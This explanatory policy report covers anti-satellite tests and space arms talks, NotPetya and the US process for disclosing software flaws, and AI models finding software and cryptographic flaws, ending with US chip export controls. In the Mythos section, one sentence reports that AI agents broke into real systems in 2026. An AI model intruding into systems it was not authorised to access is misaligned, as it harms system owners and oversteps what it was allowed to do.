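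The United States thus damaged its own satellites and an ally's without attacking anyone. In August 1963 it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of fallout on the ground contributed more to the treaty than the loss of satellites did. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962.

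The most damaging test of a conventional anti-satellite weapon took place on 11 January 2007. China fired a direct-ascent anti-satellite (DA-ASAT) missile, which flies straight to its target without entering orbit, at one of its own old weather satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* puts the debris at more than 3,500 trackable fragments, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

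On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, in an orbit slightly above that of the International Space Station. The crew, two of them Russian, had to take shelter. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* puts the number of fragments at more than 1,500. Most have since fallen. The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 2,920 pieces still in orbit from all countries' tests. Over 2,500 of those came from the Chinese test, which leaves fewer than 420 from the Russian test and all the others combined.

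| Satellite destroyed by | Altitude | Fragments tracked | Still in orbit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | About 865 km | Over 3,500 | Over 2,500 |
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | None |
| India, 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | None |
| Russia, 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,500 | Fewer than 420 |

The United States and India seem to have learned something from the Chinese shot, since both hit targets so low that all the tracked debris fell within about three years. The United States said it acted to keep a failed satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. Russia chose a higher target despite having the same evidence.

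### A pledge that outsiders can check

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Under the pledge, the United States may still own such missiles, fire them at an empty point in space and use them in war. The pledge does not cover weapons that attack from orbit.

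In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Canada was the first to follow the United States, in May, and five more states had joined by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts 34 followers, including the members of the European Union. But the United States is the only one of these countries that has ever destroyed a satellite in a test. The other three that have done so, China, India and Russia, have not made the commitment.

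The United States may also have given up little by making the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destroying a satellite in a test brings little military advantage. An armed force can learn much of what it needs from a launch that hits nothing, and Russia had flown the missile it used in 2021 several times without striking a satellite. If these tests have so little value, a pledge to stop them is weak evidence that states would give up anything they valued more.

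The main strength of the pledge is that others can check it without inspecting factories or guessing at a government's intentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the US State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch. Radars in several countries then find hundreds of objects where they had been tracking one, and the fragments' paths show when and where the collision happened.

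A ban on weapons in orbit would require deciding which satellites are weapons, and most spacecraft that can approach others have civil uses. In 2020 the American company Northrop Grumman docked a spacecraft with an ageing communications satellite to keep it in service, and in 2022 China towed one of its dead satellites out of the way. Either technique would also work on a satellite whose owner objected. International registration is of limited help. States must report the general function of each object they launch but not its detailed purpose, according to ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026), an Associated Press report.

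Under Harstad's rule for keeping agreements, governments would need more patience to keep a ban on weapons that are hard to recognise than a ban on tests that anyone can see. The rule also assumes that cooperation ends once the parties catch someone cheating, but neither the American pledge nor the General Assembly's resolution carries that penalty.

### Ban the weapon or the behaviour

Russia and China want a treaty that would keep all weapons out of space and prohibit the threat or use of force against objects there. They proposed a draft in 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and revised it in 2014. The Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov repeated the proposal at the United Nations in October 2026, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. 37 states now support a related Russian-led initiative under which each promises not to be the first to place weapons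 in space.

Russia and China point to a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional ones. Interceptors in orbit could weaken both countries' nuclear deterrents, and both governments argue that it is easier to prevent such a system than to remove it. They consider voluntary rules a poor substitute for a treaty, because a government can withdraw from them at will and the states that write them define who is "responsible". Chinese diplomats also objected that the United States gave up destructive tests only after it had finished its own.

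The United States and its allies reply that the danger lies in what a satellite does. A rule against approaching another country's satellite without warning would apply to both repair craft and weapons, and other countries could watch for violations by tracking orbits. The Russian and Chinese draft leaves verification to a possible later agreement. It also permits states to develop and stockpile ground-launched missiles, the kind of weapon China used in 2007 and Russia used in 2021. Many other governments also object that it is unclear what counts as a weapon or how anyone could tell that a state had deployed one, according to Project Ploughshares' briefing on the UN talks, *Session 4 of the #SpaceThreatsOEWG*.

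According to the Stimson Center, the United States for years opposed the draft treaty without offering an alternative, which often left it on the defensive in General Assembly votes. The shift to regulating behaviour gave it a proposal of its own. Each proposal suits the side that made it. The treaty would ban American interceptors in orbit but allow Chinese and Russian ground-based missiles, while the test ban would end demonstrations the United States no longer needed. Self-interest does not make either proposal wrong, but it helps explain why the two sides have failed to combine them.

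### The Russian nuclear programme and the 2024 veto

In February 2024 the United States warned that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon. A White House spokesman would not say whether it was nuclear but said it would violate the Outer Space Treaty. American officials later described it as a satellite that would carry a nuclear device. Russia denied developing any such weapon.

The treaty forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not from developing them on the ground. The United States and Japan drafted a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban and urged states not to develop such weapons either. On 24 April 2024, thirteen of the council's fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the text was a political manoeuvre and that the council should call for a ban on every kind of weapon in space. Its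 amendment calling for such a ban, which China supported, won seven votes, two short of the nine it needed. A separate Russian draft in May also won seven votes.

The veto does not prove that the programme exists, because Russia might have rejected an American text in 2024 even if it had no such programme. If the reports are right, though, the weapon is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers are restrained by their own exposure, because a state can be much less exposed than its enemy.

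A weapon that disables every satellite in low orbit would hurt an attacker with many satellites more than one with few. Suppose an attacker values each satellite its rival loses at half of one of its own. An attacker with 70 of every 100 satellites, facing a rival with five, would lose 70 and gain the equivalent of 2.5. An attacker with five, facing a rival with 70, would lose five and gain the equivalent of 35, so the risk to its own satellites would not deter it. Retaliation on Earth, which the calculation leaves out, may deter it, and so may the anger of other countries, including friends such as China that have many satellites of their own.

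An explosion like Starfish Prime in 1962 could damage far more satellites today. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told the Associated Press that 128 working satellites were in orbit at the end of 1967, less than a hundredth of today's number. Most now belong to private companies. Such an explosion would therefore do far more harm to third parties. It would also do far more harm to the United States, which might make it attractive to an enemy.

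### Talks and weapons in late 2026

The United Nations has tried to bring the two approaches together in a single working group, open to all member states, on preventing an arms race in space. The group is due to hold two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the timetable published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The first session, in April 2025, got stuck in the old dispute over weapons and behaviour, as Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* recounts. The researcher Jessica West and a co-author wrote that the second made "only cautious progress" and left key threats undiscussed.

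In July 2026, states brought more concrete proposals. Canada presented a paper on turning the norm against destructive tests into a formal rule, and Pakistan offered language for both a treaty and voluntary principles, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*. The group's recommendations are due in mid-2028, which leaves time to negotiate. But its second year, which ended with the November session at the midpoint of its term, yielded "arguably very little", according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the trade publication Breaking Defense.

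The weapons programmes moved faster than the talks. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", but he would not describe them. It was the first such public statement by an American official. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggests that he may have meant jammers, which create no debris (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that commanders could use the weapons for "offensive and defensive purposes" (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026).

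In late October China attempted to intercept a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from the satellite Shiyan-33. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, calls it the first publicly known demonstration of its kind. It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon from space and said it had tried to hide this behind a launch from the ground. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, points out that Paparo's account leaves some doubt about whether the missile was the target.

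The test is relevant to the argument over verification. Chinese state media had described Shiyan-33 as a scientific satellite. Commercial companies tracked its changes in altitude and photographed its solar panels and what appear to be movable thrusters, which shows that outsiders can now learn much more about a suspicious satellite than they could in 2008. But the photographs did not establish the satellite's purpose. The clearest evidence of that came when it fired, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent deployment.

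It also weakens China's standing as a sponsor of that treaty, though Beijing can point to American plans in response. The Golden Dome missile defence programme aims to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to twelve companies and hopes for a first test in 2028. Two of Reuters' sources said that American officials see the Chinese weapon as a threat to satellites as well as missiles, and the American interceptors would presumably threaten both too.

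The 2022 pledge doesn't cover either country's interceptors, because they are fired from orbit. Hitting a ballistic missile would leave less long-lasting debris than hitting a satellite, because the missile is moving too slowly to stay in orbit, though some pieces of the interceptor might stay up longer. If either country tested the same weapon by destroying a satellite at 800 km, the fragments could stay in orbit for a century or more, but the test would not break any promise either country has made.

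### How far exposure has restrained states

In December 2026 Meink said that America and its allies had limited their development of space weapons to discourage others, because a serious conflict in orbit would do great economic and military damage to all sides. He added that, after decades of Chinese tests, it had become "irresponsible" not to prepare. This matches the theory of how restraint fails, in which one side stops believing that holding back will influence the other, even though a conflict would still be damaging. Samson fears that the announcement will give China and Russia an excuse for their own programmes, and that the United States has the most to lose because it relies most on satellites.

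Destructive tests have become rarer. No state is known to have destroyed a satellite since November 2021, and no state has ever destroyed another country's satellite in war. Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack space systems, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), but in current conflicts armed forces use only methods that destroy nothing in orbit. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes large-scale signal jamming and "spoofing" (broadcasting false signals) by Russia, Iran and others.

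Concern for the orbit does not explain all of this. Jamming is cheap and easy to deny, and the attacker can switch it off. It can affect one region without disrupting the satellite's other customers, so a commander might well prefer it even if destroying a satellite left no debris. The gap in tests since 2021 is also shorter than earlier ones, and a state that has shown it can hit a satellite has less reason to do so again. The best evidence that debris matters to states is the low altitude of the American and Indian targets, but the Russian test is evidence against it. Exposure to debris seems to influence how states attack satellites more than whether they prepare to.

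Methods that leave no debris can still harm people outside the conflict. Jamming satellite navigation disrupts civilian aircraft and ships. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia attacked the ground network of Viasat, an American satellite operator whose customers included the Ukrainian military. They disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

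## NotPetya and the security of software used everywhere

Five years before the Viasat attack, malware aimed at Ukraine spread much further. On 27 June 2017, attackers delivered NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax-accounting program common in Ukrainian businesses. Once inside a company's network, the malware spread on its own, using a flaw in Microsoft Windows and passwords it collected along the way. It scrambled the machines' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the data.

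Ukraine, the United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia, which denied it. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the legal database of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, puts Ukraine's share of the affected systems at 80 per cent. The malware entered multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices and spread to their networks at home. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions* reports that the victims, in more than 65 countries, included Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

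| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals, United States) | $870 million |
| FedEx (delivery, United States) | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials, France) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping, Denmark) | $300 million |
| Mondelez (snacks, United States) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods, Britain) | $129 million |

These six losses add up to about $2.3 billion. The White House put the worldwide total at $10 billion, a rough figure that nobody can check company by company. Early estimates were far too low. Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers, expected total costs of $850 million, according to Fortune (2017), less than Merck alone later reported. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war, and Merck won twice in New Jersey's courts before its insurers settled in 2024. Russia has paid no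 compensation, whereas the Soviet Union paid Canada some for Cosmos 954.

### A flaw kept secret

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also helps protect American government networks. It reportedly exploited the Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue. In 2017 former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had gained exceptional intelligence from it. The NSA has not confirmed this, and CCDCOE describes the tool only as "possibly" the agency's work.

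By these accounts, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. The attackers behind WannaCry, which struck hospitals, businesses and governments in May, used the leaked code, and so did those behind NotPetya.

A secret software flaw gives a country an advantage only while it remains unfixed, and the country's own citizens usually run the same software as its enemies. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, the fix protects both American hospitals and Russian ministries, while keeping the flaw secret leaves both exposed. American companies bore nearly two-thirds of the losses in the table above.

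The NSA's secrecy explains only part of the damage. Companies had more than three months to install the patch, and NotPetya could use stolen passwords to reach patched machines. The attackers might also have found another flaw. But if the NSA had reported the original flaw to Microsoft in 2012, far fewer machines would have been open to attack in 2017, and thieves could not have taken a finished tool that worked on most of the world's office computers.

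### How the United States decides what to disclose

The US government makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from about 2010. It published a new VEP charter in November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers leak increased demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

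Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies. A board then decides whether to disclose it. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security. Its members consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and vote if they cannot agree. If they decide to disclose a flaw, they aim to tell the software's maker within seven working days. If they keep it secret, they review it again a year later.

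Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports his view that the government might need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A spy agency that disclosed every flaw it found would lose access to terrorists, weapons smugglers and hostile hackers, and rivals would not have to do the same. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services benefit.

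Joyce's case is much stronger if other people rarely find the same flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied some 200 secret flaws and the tools that exploited them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of flaws in *Taking Stock* (2017) and put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. After five years, outsiders would have found a quarter of the stockpile at RAND's rate and more than half at 15 per cent. Neither study could count flaws that rivals found and kept secret, and neither rate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue was lost.

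Outsiders cannot judge how well the board chooses. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these had come up for review in earlier years, so the board sometimes changes its mind. The number it kept is classified, and the report lists the number patched as "unknown". Some flaws never reach the board. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points to loopholes that let agencies withhold flaws from review, and the charter allows an exception when an agreement with a seller or a foreign partner forbids sharing. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, raises particular concern about the tools the government buys.

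### Why companies leave themselves exposed

Disclosure helps only if people then install the patch. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why sensible companies may not install it. Kunreuther and Heal first modelled airlines, which could screen their own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from other airlines, and then extended the model to computer networks.

Suppose two companies have linked networks. An unprotected company has a 20% chance of a direct breach, which would cost it 100. Protection stops direct breaches but not those that arrive through the partner. An unprotected partner has a 50% chance of passing on a breach. A second breach does no further damage.

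If the partner is protected, protection removes an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, so it is worth up to 20. If the partner is unprotected, half the time the company would suffer a breach through the partner anyway, and protection is worth only 10. The table gives one company's expected cost when protection costs 15:

| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company protected | 15 | 65 |
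| Company unprotected | 20 | 60 |

If a company's partner is protected, the company does best to protect itself too, paying 15 to avoid a loss of 20. It does best not to pay for protection if its partner is unprotected. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both companies are protected at a cost of 15 each, or neither is, at a cost of 60 each. Two companies can remain stuck in the worse outcome even though both know about the better one.

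This is a coordination problem, but it would become a prisoners' dilemma at a cost of 30. The range of costs that allows two stable outcomes also depends on how easily breaches spread. In Kunreuther and Heal's own example, the partner passes on a breach with a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 1,000, and the range runs from 180 to 200.

The problem is worse in larger networks. In the version for computers, if the chance of passing on a breach is 0.5, each extra unprotected partner halves the value of protection, which falls to 5 with two such partners, 2.5 with three and less than 0.02 with ten. One careless company can therefore put many careful ones at risk, as with a weakest-link good.

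In the two-company example, a fine of slightly more than 5 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice even for a company whose partner had none. Both companies would then protect themselves, and neither would pay the fine. Making companies liable for the breaches they pass on would give them an even stronger incentive, but tracing a breach to its source is slow and costly. An industry association could also require its members to refuse connections to unprotected outsiders. Governments can impose fines and liability at home but have little power over a careless partner abroad. According to the magazine WIRED, NotPetya reached Maersk through a single computer in Odesa that ran M.E.Doc.

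In the model, attacks arrive at a fixed rate, like accidents. But an intelligence service chooses its targets, and when some companies take precautions, it may turn to others that have become the easiest way in. The model therefore fits NotPetya's spread outside Ukraine, which the attackers do not seem to have directed, better than it fits the original attack.

### What victims can and cannot restore

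Maersk was able to rebuild most of what NotPetya destroyed. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. But the company came close to a much longer shutdown. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), which quotes WIRED's history of the attack, reports that staff found recent backups of almost every server except the domain controllers, about 150 machines that held the map of the network and the rules on who could use what. Each kept a copy of the others' data, which would have been enough if only a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped all but one at the same time. The remaining one, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

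Such damage is systemic but mostly reversible, so the argument about irreversible harm has to rest on other kinds of cyber attack, such as data theft. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office. Those people cannot change their fingerprints, so replacing the office's computers would not undo the harm.

Nobody could recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it, and attackers used it in two worldwide outbreaks within three months. But a leaked tool becomes less effective as owners patch or replace their machines, so the harm shrinks over the years, unlike the harm from stolen fingerprints.

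### Rules at the United Nations

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber attacks. States should also encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, but that norm does not oblige intelligence agencies to reveal flaws they keep secret.

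The norms are voluntary, and they did not prevent NotPetya, which disrupted Ukrainian banks, power companies and the main airport two years after Russia's expert had approved them. In the same month as the attack, a new group of UN experts failed to agree on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber attacks. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in 2018, and the United States later charged six Russian intelligence officers, but the norms set no penalty for breaking them.

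In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their series of temporary working groups with a permanent Global Mechanism and to hold its organisational meeting by March 2026. It will hold a plenary session every year, with one thematic group on specific threats and another on helping countries build their defences. A permanent body saves states from renegotiating the forum every few years. Critics object that it decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and that it has no power to investigate an attack. Governments can also object to the participation of companies and research groups, which find and repair most software flaws. As in the talks on space weapons, Russia wants a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies prefer to apply existing law and norms.

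The UN Convention against Cybercrime will bind the states that join it, but it needs forty ratifications to take effect and is not yet in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States was not among them. The convention requires members to criminalize hacking and related acts and to help one another collect electronic evidence. This help should be most useful to countries outside the Budapest Convention of 2001.

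Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, oppose the convention because its duty to share evidence covers any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the government. Members may, but need not, refuse a request that they believe is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because they often test systems without permission and the convention does not clearly protect them. That fear could lead them to report fewer flaws. The convention would have made little difference to NotPetya, since Russia would have been very unlikely to help prosecute its own officers.

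### Early access to flaw-finding AI

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The company did not release it to the public, but gave early access through Project Glasswing to organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 more that maintain important software. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests with Mythos had found flaws even in secret US government systems.

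Access to Mythos was a club good, available only to members of the group, but some of the benefits were public. When the Linux Foundation's programmers fix a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux can install the fix. But a bank outside the group could not use Mythos to examine its own private software, and countries with no company in the group had to depend on the choices of countries that had one. There were good reasons to limit access, since the same abilities help attackers, and AI agents themselves broke into real systems in 2026.

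Finding a flaw in shared software is close to a best-shot good, because one capable finder can be enough for everyone. Installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link good. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, found that many businesses had changed their practices quickly but that progress across the industry was uneven. Many companies take weeks or months to install patches. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, so a faster stream of fixes may leave slow companies in more danger. Kovacs (2026) reports in SecurityWeek that Google found the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, which a self-spreading attack needs to do.

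The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on these flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered Gold Eagle's promises overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) must change because AI will soon find a very large number of software flaws. One reason to think so is that outsiders can rediscover flaws a government has kept secret. If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery to 50 per cent, outsiders would find all but about 3 per cent of a secret stockpile within five years. A government would then gain less from each flaw it kept and expose its own citizens to more risk. However, a government with access to the best models could replace lost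 flaws faster than its rivals, so AI might make hoarding easier even though each flaw would stay secret for less time.

### HAWK and the encryption already in use

Software makers can usually patch a programming error in days. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to fix, because banks, browsers, cars and power grids may all rely on the same method. Several governments want to replace today's methods before quantum computers can break them. NIST, the American standards agency, has been choosing the replacements by inviting experts to attack the candidates.

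HAWK was a candidate scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no user had to replace anything.

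The result is good evidence for having AI attack a design before anyone depends on it. One company spent a small sum and spared every future user a weak standard, including users in rival states. The result is weaker evidence that the remaining designs are secure, because next year's models may break a design that today's models cannot.

Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI said they had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with the help of unreleased models. Both companies reported the flaws to the US government and withheld the methods. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to the new standards, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported for The Record. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026)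 reports that eight American technology companies backed the call.

The government did not name the affected methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) criticises NIST for saying very little and writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. The public and independent specialists have only hints to work from. Secrecy gives defenders time, since publishing the methods would help attackers at once, and users can switch to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. It also leaves the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, with knowledge that most other governments presumably lack. EternalBlue posed the same dilemma, but this time the government has at least told everyone to switch.

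There is some doubt about the new standards too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connects the warning with papers that Anthropic had published days earlier, which weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards. Anthropic says that the newly reported weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. But it had said the papers left it "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, although the papers offered no practical way to break either one. Security specialists therefore advise organisations to build systems that let them easily replace one cryptographic method with another.

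Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and American federal agencies have until 2030. Anyone who has already recorded messages encrypted with the weak methods can keep them until an attack becomes practical, and changing the encryption now will not protect those copies.

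## US controls on advanced chips and the case for national advantage

Advanced chips are a much stronger basis for national advantage than a stockpile of secret software flaws, which is weak partly because thieves can copy it. Companies need tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading AI model, and nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead in AI by limiting the chips China can buy.

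### The case for staying ahead

*A Competitiveness Agenda*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is among the fullest statements of the case for national advantage. SCSP is a non-profit group founded in 2021 by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. SCSP's argument rests heavily on deterrence. The United States came out of the Cold War with an unmatched lead in military technology, but SCSP believes that China and Russia have largely caught up. If rivals doubt that America can still defend its allies, they may be tempted to use force. SCSP therefore calls a strong deterrent a "necessary precondition" for any more positive agenda. A government that expects to lose a war is unlikely to give much attention to problems such as orbital debris.

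A lead also brings bargaining power. Modern weapons, cars and networks depend on particular materials, factories and skills, and whoever controls these can threaten to withhold them. SCSP thinks China is trying to control every stage of magnet, battery and semiconductor production for this reason, while American companies have moved much of their manufacturing to East Asia.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, puts more weight on standards. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for AI and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls for the government to help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and to keep advanced chips from adversaries. These aims conflict in countries that deal with both the United States and its adversaries. Malaysia, for example, buys American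 chips, and Chinese companies rent computing power there.

A lead may also give a developer time to be careful, since one that is far ahead can stop to test a dangerous system. This benefit depends on whether the leader uses its lead for caution, which researchers have studied with formal models of technology races.

A leader can also supply a public good alone, without negotiating over who will pay, as the United States did with the Global Positioning System (GPS). In May 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, which made it about ten times more accurate. Yet Russia, China and the European Union have spent billions on their own satellite navigation systems, even though GPS is free, partly because the American military could deny them the signal. Countries that depend on American chips have the same reason to look for alternatives.

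China's version of the doctrine aims to escape such dependence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to pursue self-reliance in AI and to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 economic plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. China had set similar goals years before the American controls of 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to share them.

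### Why chips can be withheld

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) divides the ingredients of an AI model into algorithms, data and hardware. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She explains that a valuable secret about algorithms may be a single sentence, which a researcher can take to a new employer. Even a finished model is only a file of several terabytes. Stolen chip designs, however, are of limited use without a leading factory to make the chips.

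Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns on the chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips also need fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

The stage with the least capacity limits chip output. If the world has enough EUV machines for ten million chips but enough memory for only six million, it can make six million. A country that controls any one stage can therefore limit the whole industry, just as one careless contributor can spoil a weakest-link good.

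The United States cannot run this policy alone. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added limits on some older equipment. If either country lifted its restrictions, China would get the machines and American toolmakers would have lost sales for nothing. Some senators want to compel both allies to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. National advantage in chips already depends on a small international agreement, which its members are tempted to leave, as with other such agreements.

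### The controls from 2022 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its policy has tightened overall since 2022, but with several reversals.

| Date | American measure | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that combine fast processing with fast connections, and on chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells versions with slower connections |
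| October 2023 | Limits based on processing power alone | Nvidia sells the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | The government reverses it in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the stronger H200 | Many approvals, few deliveries |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for sales to five more countries | Too early to tell |

The 2022 BIS rule covered only chips that met thresholds for two features, so a company could comply by weakening one of them. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. The 2023 rule replaced the connection test with limits based on "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scored about 15,800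 because it could perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the H20 scored about 2,400.

The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to any company headquartered in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operates (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that rule. It had halted sales of the H20 chip in April, but reversed that decision three months later (Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

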